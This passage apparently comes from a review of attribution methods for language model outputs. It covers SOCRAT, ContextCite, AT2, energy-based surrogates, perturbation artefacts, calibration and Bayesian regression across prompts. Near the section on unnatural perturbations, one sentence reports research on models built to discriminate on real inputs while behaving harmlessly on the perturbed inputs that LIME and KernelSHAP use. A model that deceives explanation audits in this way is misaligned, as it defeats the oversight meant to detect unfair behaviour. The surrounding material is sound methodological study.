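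Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, argue that sentences are also more meaningful units, since a token is ambiguous without the context of a sentence. However, a sentence's influence doesn't show which word was responsible. If "The refund does not apply to sale items" strongly influences an answer, that influence may or may not depend on the word "not".

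The output also causes problems, because SOCRAT records whether a particular word appears, but a language model can express the same fact in many ways. Suppose the original answer was "The contract ends in March" and the model now replies "It expires at the end of the first quarter". A test for the word "March" would record a change, although the meaning is almost the same. Requiring the whole answer to match would be even worse. If a model samples its output and gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.8, it will repeat the exact answer only about once in 70,000 attempts, even with the same prompt every time. Almost every outcome in the regression would then be zero.

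One remedy is an *entailment* test, in which a second model checks whether the new answer implies the original statement. Rezaee and colleagues use such a test to evaluate their explanations. Its yes-or-no output suits logistic regression, but its mistakes bias the weights. Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the probability of the original statement from 0.95 to 0.05, an influence of 5.89 in log-odds. If the entailment model is wrong 10% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, the recorded frequencies will be 0.86 and 0.14, and the estimated influence will be 3.63. More queries would narrow the interval around 3.63 without removing the bias.

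Another remedy is to keep the original answer fixed and compute how probable it is after each perturbation. This avoids the problems caused by paraphrased answers and random sampling, but it requires token probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities are easy to obtain from a model that runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

### Current attribution methods

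ContextCite, a 2024 method from MIT researchers, attributes a model's answer to parts of the context that the user supplied, and its scores can serve as citations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the general approach, which is to remove random sets of *sources* and fit a linear surrogate, as in LIME, to the probability of the original answer. Sources can be sentences, paragraphs or tokens. Each new answer needs its own surrogate and set of removals.

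AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, avoids this cost by learning how to use attention. A language model has many *attention heads*, components that each compute their own attention scores. In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini had to find an American football player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head concentrated on the three field-goal distances, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. AT2 scores source i as

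Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i),

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source while the model writes the answer, and θₗₕ is how far to trust that head. AT2 learns the θ values once, from removals on a set of training examples, and can then score new answers without any removals.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that need removals for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. When they used it to discard unimportant parts of the context, models answered questions from a standard dataset more accurately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used attention to check the results of SOCRAT's perturbations, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues use perturbations to decide which attention heads to trust. The second approach is better founded because removing text shows directly how the answer changes.

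AT2 gives each source a single score with no interval. Its evaluation measures how much the answer's log-probability falls after removing the k highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over random removals. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither result, so the evaluation does not test whether the scores have the right size. A Bayesian version could put a posterior on the θ values, but that would describe how useful each head is on average over the training examples. The error for a particular answer could be much larger.

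Shilpika and colleagues use a model's own probabilities in a different way. For a prompt token, their score is

log [P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)].

They get the lower probability by averaging over every token that could stand in that position, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.15 on average with the alternatives, the score is log 4, or 1.39. This is a change in log-probability, whereas a SOCRAT influence is a change in log-odds.

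Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused reply, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made this reply more probable. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. Changing the prompt and rerunning the model is a more convincing way to check a score than comparing the score with attention.

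If the average covers every possible token, the score has no sampling error and would not need an interval like SOCRAT's. But because it measures one token at a time, it can miss redundant evidence, like the paired triggers in Delaunay's tests. If two sentences both contained the launch date, both copies could get scores near zero. Shilpika and colleagues also report *entropies*, which are higher when more other tokens would fit a position. An entropy describes the prompt token, not the accuracy of its score, so it is not an error bar.

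Rezaee and colleagues assume that the investigator can see only text. They collect a language model's responses to many prompts and train a smaller network to give each prompt and response an *energy*, which should be low if the two belong together. With h = exp(−energy/τ), where τ is a temperature, the training minimizes

−log [h(true pair) / (h(true pair) + Σ h(false pairs))].

Some of the false pairs combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response. Others contain responses written by people or by other models. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with a given output sentence and the rest have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short. Once trained, this network works without querying the language model again.

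In one test, the energy network had to choose between a sentence that supported an output sentence and a distractor on the same topic. It chose correctly in 95.4% of cases when trained on both kinds of false pairs, and in 57.2% when trained only to recognize the language model's style. This shows that the network can distinguish logical support from a shared topic, but not that it has learned how this particular language model uses its prompt, since another model wrote the test cases. In another test, the second network's top sentence was, in 75% of cases, among those that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement measures plausibility rather than actual influence, and they describe their method as observational, not causal.

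The network gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, which is then rounded to mark the sentence as influential or not in the final explanation. The network is not trained to make these numbers match probabilities, so a value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the sentence influenced the output.

| Method | Access needed | Result for each input part | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRAT | Text only | Weight in log-odds | Yes |
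| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | Linear weight | No |
| AT2 | Attention scores, plus answer probabilities for training | Weighted sum of attention | No |
| Probabilistic attribution | Token probabilities | Log of a ratio of probabilities | No |
| Energy-based surrogate | Text only | Selected or not selected | No |

Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty in explanations and attribution for large language models as two separate open problems. They ask whether an attribution should be a probability distribution and, if so, what the distribution for a single feature would mean. They are mainly concerned that a second model trained in the same way might rely on different features, which an explanation should reflect. This matters for studying a training method, but someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer is interested only in that model, so the limited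 number of perturbations is the more relevant source of uncertainty. SOCRAT and BayesLIME already provide intervals for this second kind of uncertainty, although BayesLIME's come from linear regression.

Bayesian logistic regression could also give intervals for how much each sentence in a prompt influences a language model's output. For a prompt with 12 sentences, a researcher could remove random sets of sentences 200 times, apply an entailment test to each answer, and fit a constant and 12 weights. At their narrowest, the intervals would be about ±0.55. Rezaee and colleagues include a similar method in their comparisons, a version of LIME that removes sentences and scores how much the new answer differs from the original. It uses a linear surrogate and, like ordinary LIME, gives no intervals.

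### Unnatural perturbations

Removing words or sentences can produce inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Sarpong and Commey call these *off-manifold* perturbations and argue that the model is extrapolating when it responds to them, so its response may reveal little about how it handled the original input. For example, a language model given half a set of instructions may ask for clarification instead of answering, because the prompt no longer makes sense. This can happen even if the missing sentences did not influence the original answer.

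Removing a sentence can make the prompt less coherent, which can give every sentence a false influence. If each removal lowers the log-odds of the original answer by 0.5 for this reason alone, every sentence gets an extra weight of 0.5 and, with enough queries, an interval that excludes zero. Adding the number of surviving sentences as a predictor can't correct this, because that number is the sum of the existing columns. A better check is to add a sentence that fits the prompt but has no bearing on the answer, such as a polite remark. If it also gets a weight of about 0.5, weights of that size are not evidence of a specific influence.

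SOCRAT generates fluent replacements, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs but does not remove it. Its autoencoder changed "The part you play in making the news is very important" to "The key you play in making the news is very important", which is close to natural English. With a larger scaling factor, it produced "In 50 interviews established in place the news is also important". Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping perturbations close to realistic data, but note that the model generating them then needs checking too.

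Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, measured how perturbations affect a model's confidence. When a classifier is *calibrated*, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct, for example. They replaced increasing shares of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with zeros and found that calibration error tended to rise in all three classifiers they tested.

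To correct this, they divided the classifiers' raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, with a separate temperature for each of ten perturbation levels. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident without changing which label it ranks first. The largest calibration error fell by 96% to 0.014 for the first classifier, by 95% to 0.013 for the second and by 85% to 0.030 for the third.

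The explanations also became more similar to human judgements of which parts of an image matter:

| Classifier | Shapley values, before | Shapley values, after | LIME, before | LIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| ViT | 0.126 | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| SigLip | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.204 | 0.211 |

The numbers are rank correlations with human annotations. Even the best is low, and LIME gained little. Human judgements also do not directly test what a classifier uses. Strictly speaking, the explanation after recalibration describes an adjusted classifier. With two possible labels, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds for every perturbation it applies to, and the influences change accordingly.

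Decker and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that limits how far miscalibration can distort an explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error per feature is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)). For 95% probability, the last term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4, and the bound is uninformative at that level. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover only images, and Decker and colleagues leave language to future work.

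Sarpong and Commey also describe research showing that a model can be built to discriminate on real inputs but behave harmlessly on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP send it.

### Effects averaged over many prompts

Researchers already commonly use Bayesian logistic regression to study language models. They usually collect answers to many prompts and estimate how a recurring feature changes the answers on average, rather than perturbing a single prompt.

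*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) estimates how accuracy differs between active and passive sentences. The training sentences have the active structure, so passive sentences test whether a learner can generalize. The regression codes active voice as 0.5 and passive voice as −0.5, so the weight for voice is the full difference in log-odds. If accuracy were 95% on active sentences and 80% on passive ones, the weight would be about 1.56. The regression is *mixed-effects*, so groups of related observations can have their own baselines or effects. Four chains of random draws give 40,000 posterior samples after an initial period, and the analysis counts an effect as present if its 95% credible interval excludes zero.

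The priors are Gaussians centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, which the paper describes as relatively uninformative. On the log-odds scale, however, such a prior on the constant favours extreme baseline accuracies, giving a probability of about 65% to values below 1% or above 99%. This hardly matters with plenty of data, but it could in a regression on 50 perturbations. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) instead uses the Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 that Gelman and colleagues recommend. It applies logistic regression when a model's answer is either the subject or the object of a sentence, and linear regression when the answer is a probability.

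*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can tell what someone believes when that belief is false. Its logistic regression predicts correct answers from the model's size, its type of training, whether the belief is true or false, and whether the prompt explicitly states what the person knows. The regression gives each model family its own baseline and includes every interaction between the four factors, so the effect of stating what the person knows can differ between small and large models.

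A precise estimate of an average effect can still be a poor guide to the effect on a particular output. Suppose that an explicit cue raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on average, but the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. With thousands of prompts, the interval for the average might be 0.9 to 1.1, but the cue would lower the chance of a correct answer for 31% of prompts, and the middle 95% of effects would run from −2.9 to 4.9. Even if the average were zero, the cue could determine whether the answer is correct for many prompts.

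Variation between prompts could, however, provide a better prior for explaining a single output than SOCRAT's, which is the same for every token. For a feature that recurs across prompts, such as an instruction to answer briefly, an investigator could estimate the average and spread of its influence from other prompts and use them as the prior for a new one. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a well-tested influence such as the earlier 3.58 ± 1.14 would move only to about 3.4. An influence that the perturbations barely tested would stay near 1, with an interval almost as wide as the spread between prompts. Estimating that spread requires several perturbations of each earlier prompt, and the prior becomes less reliable the more those prompts differ from the new one.
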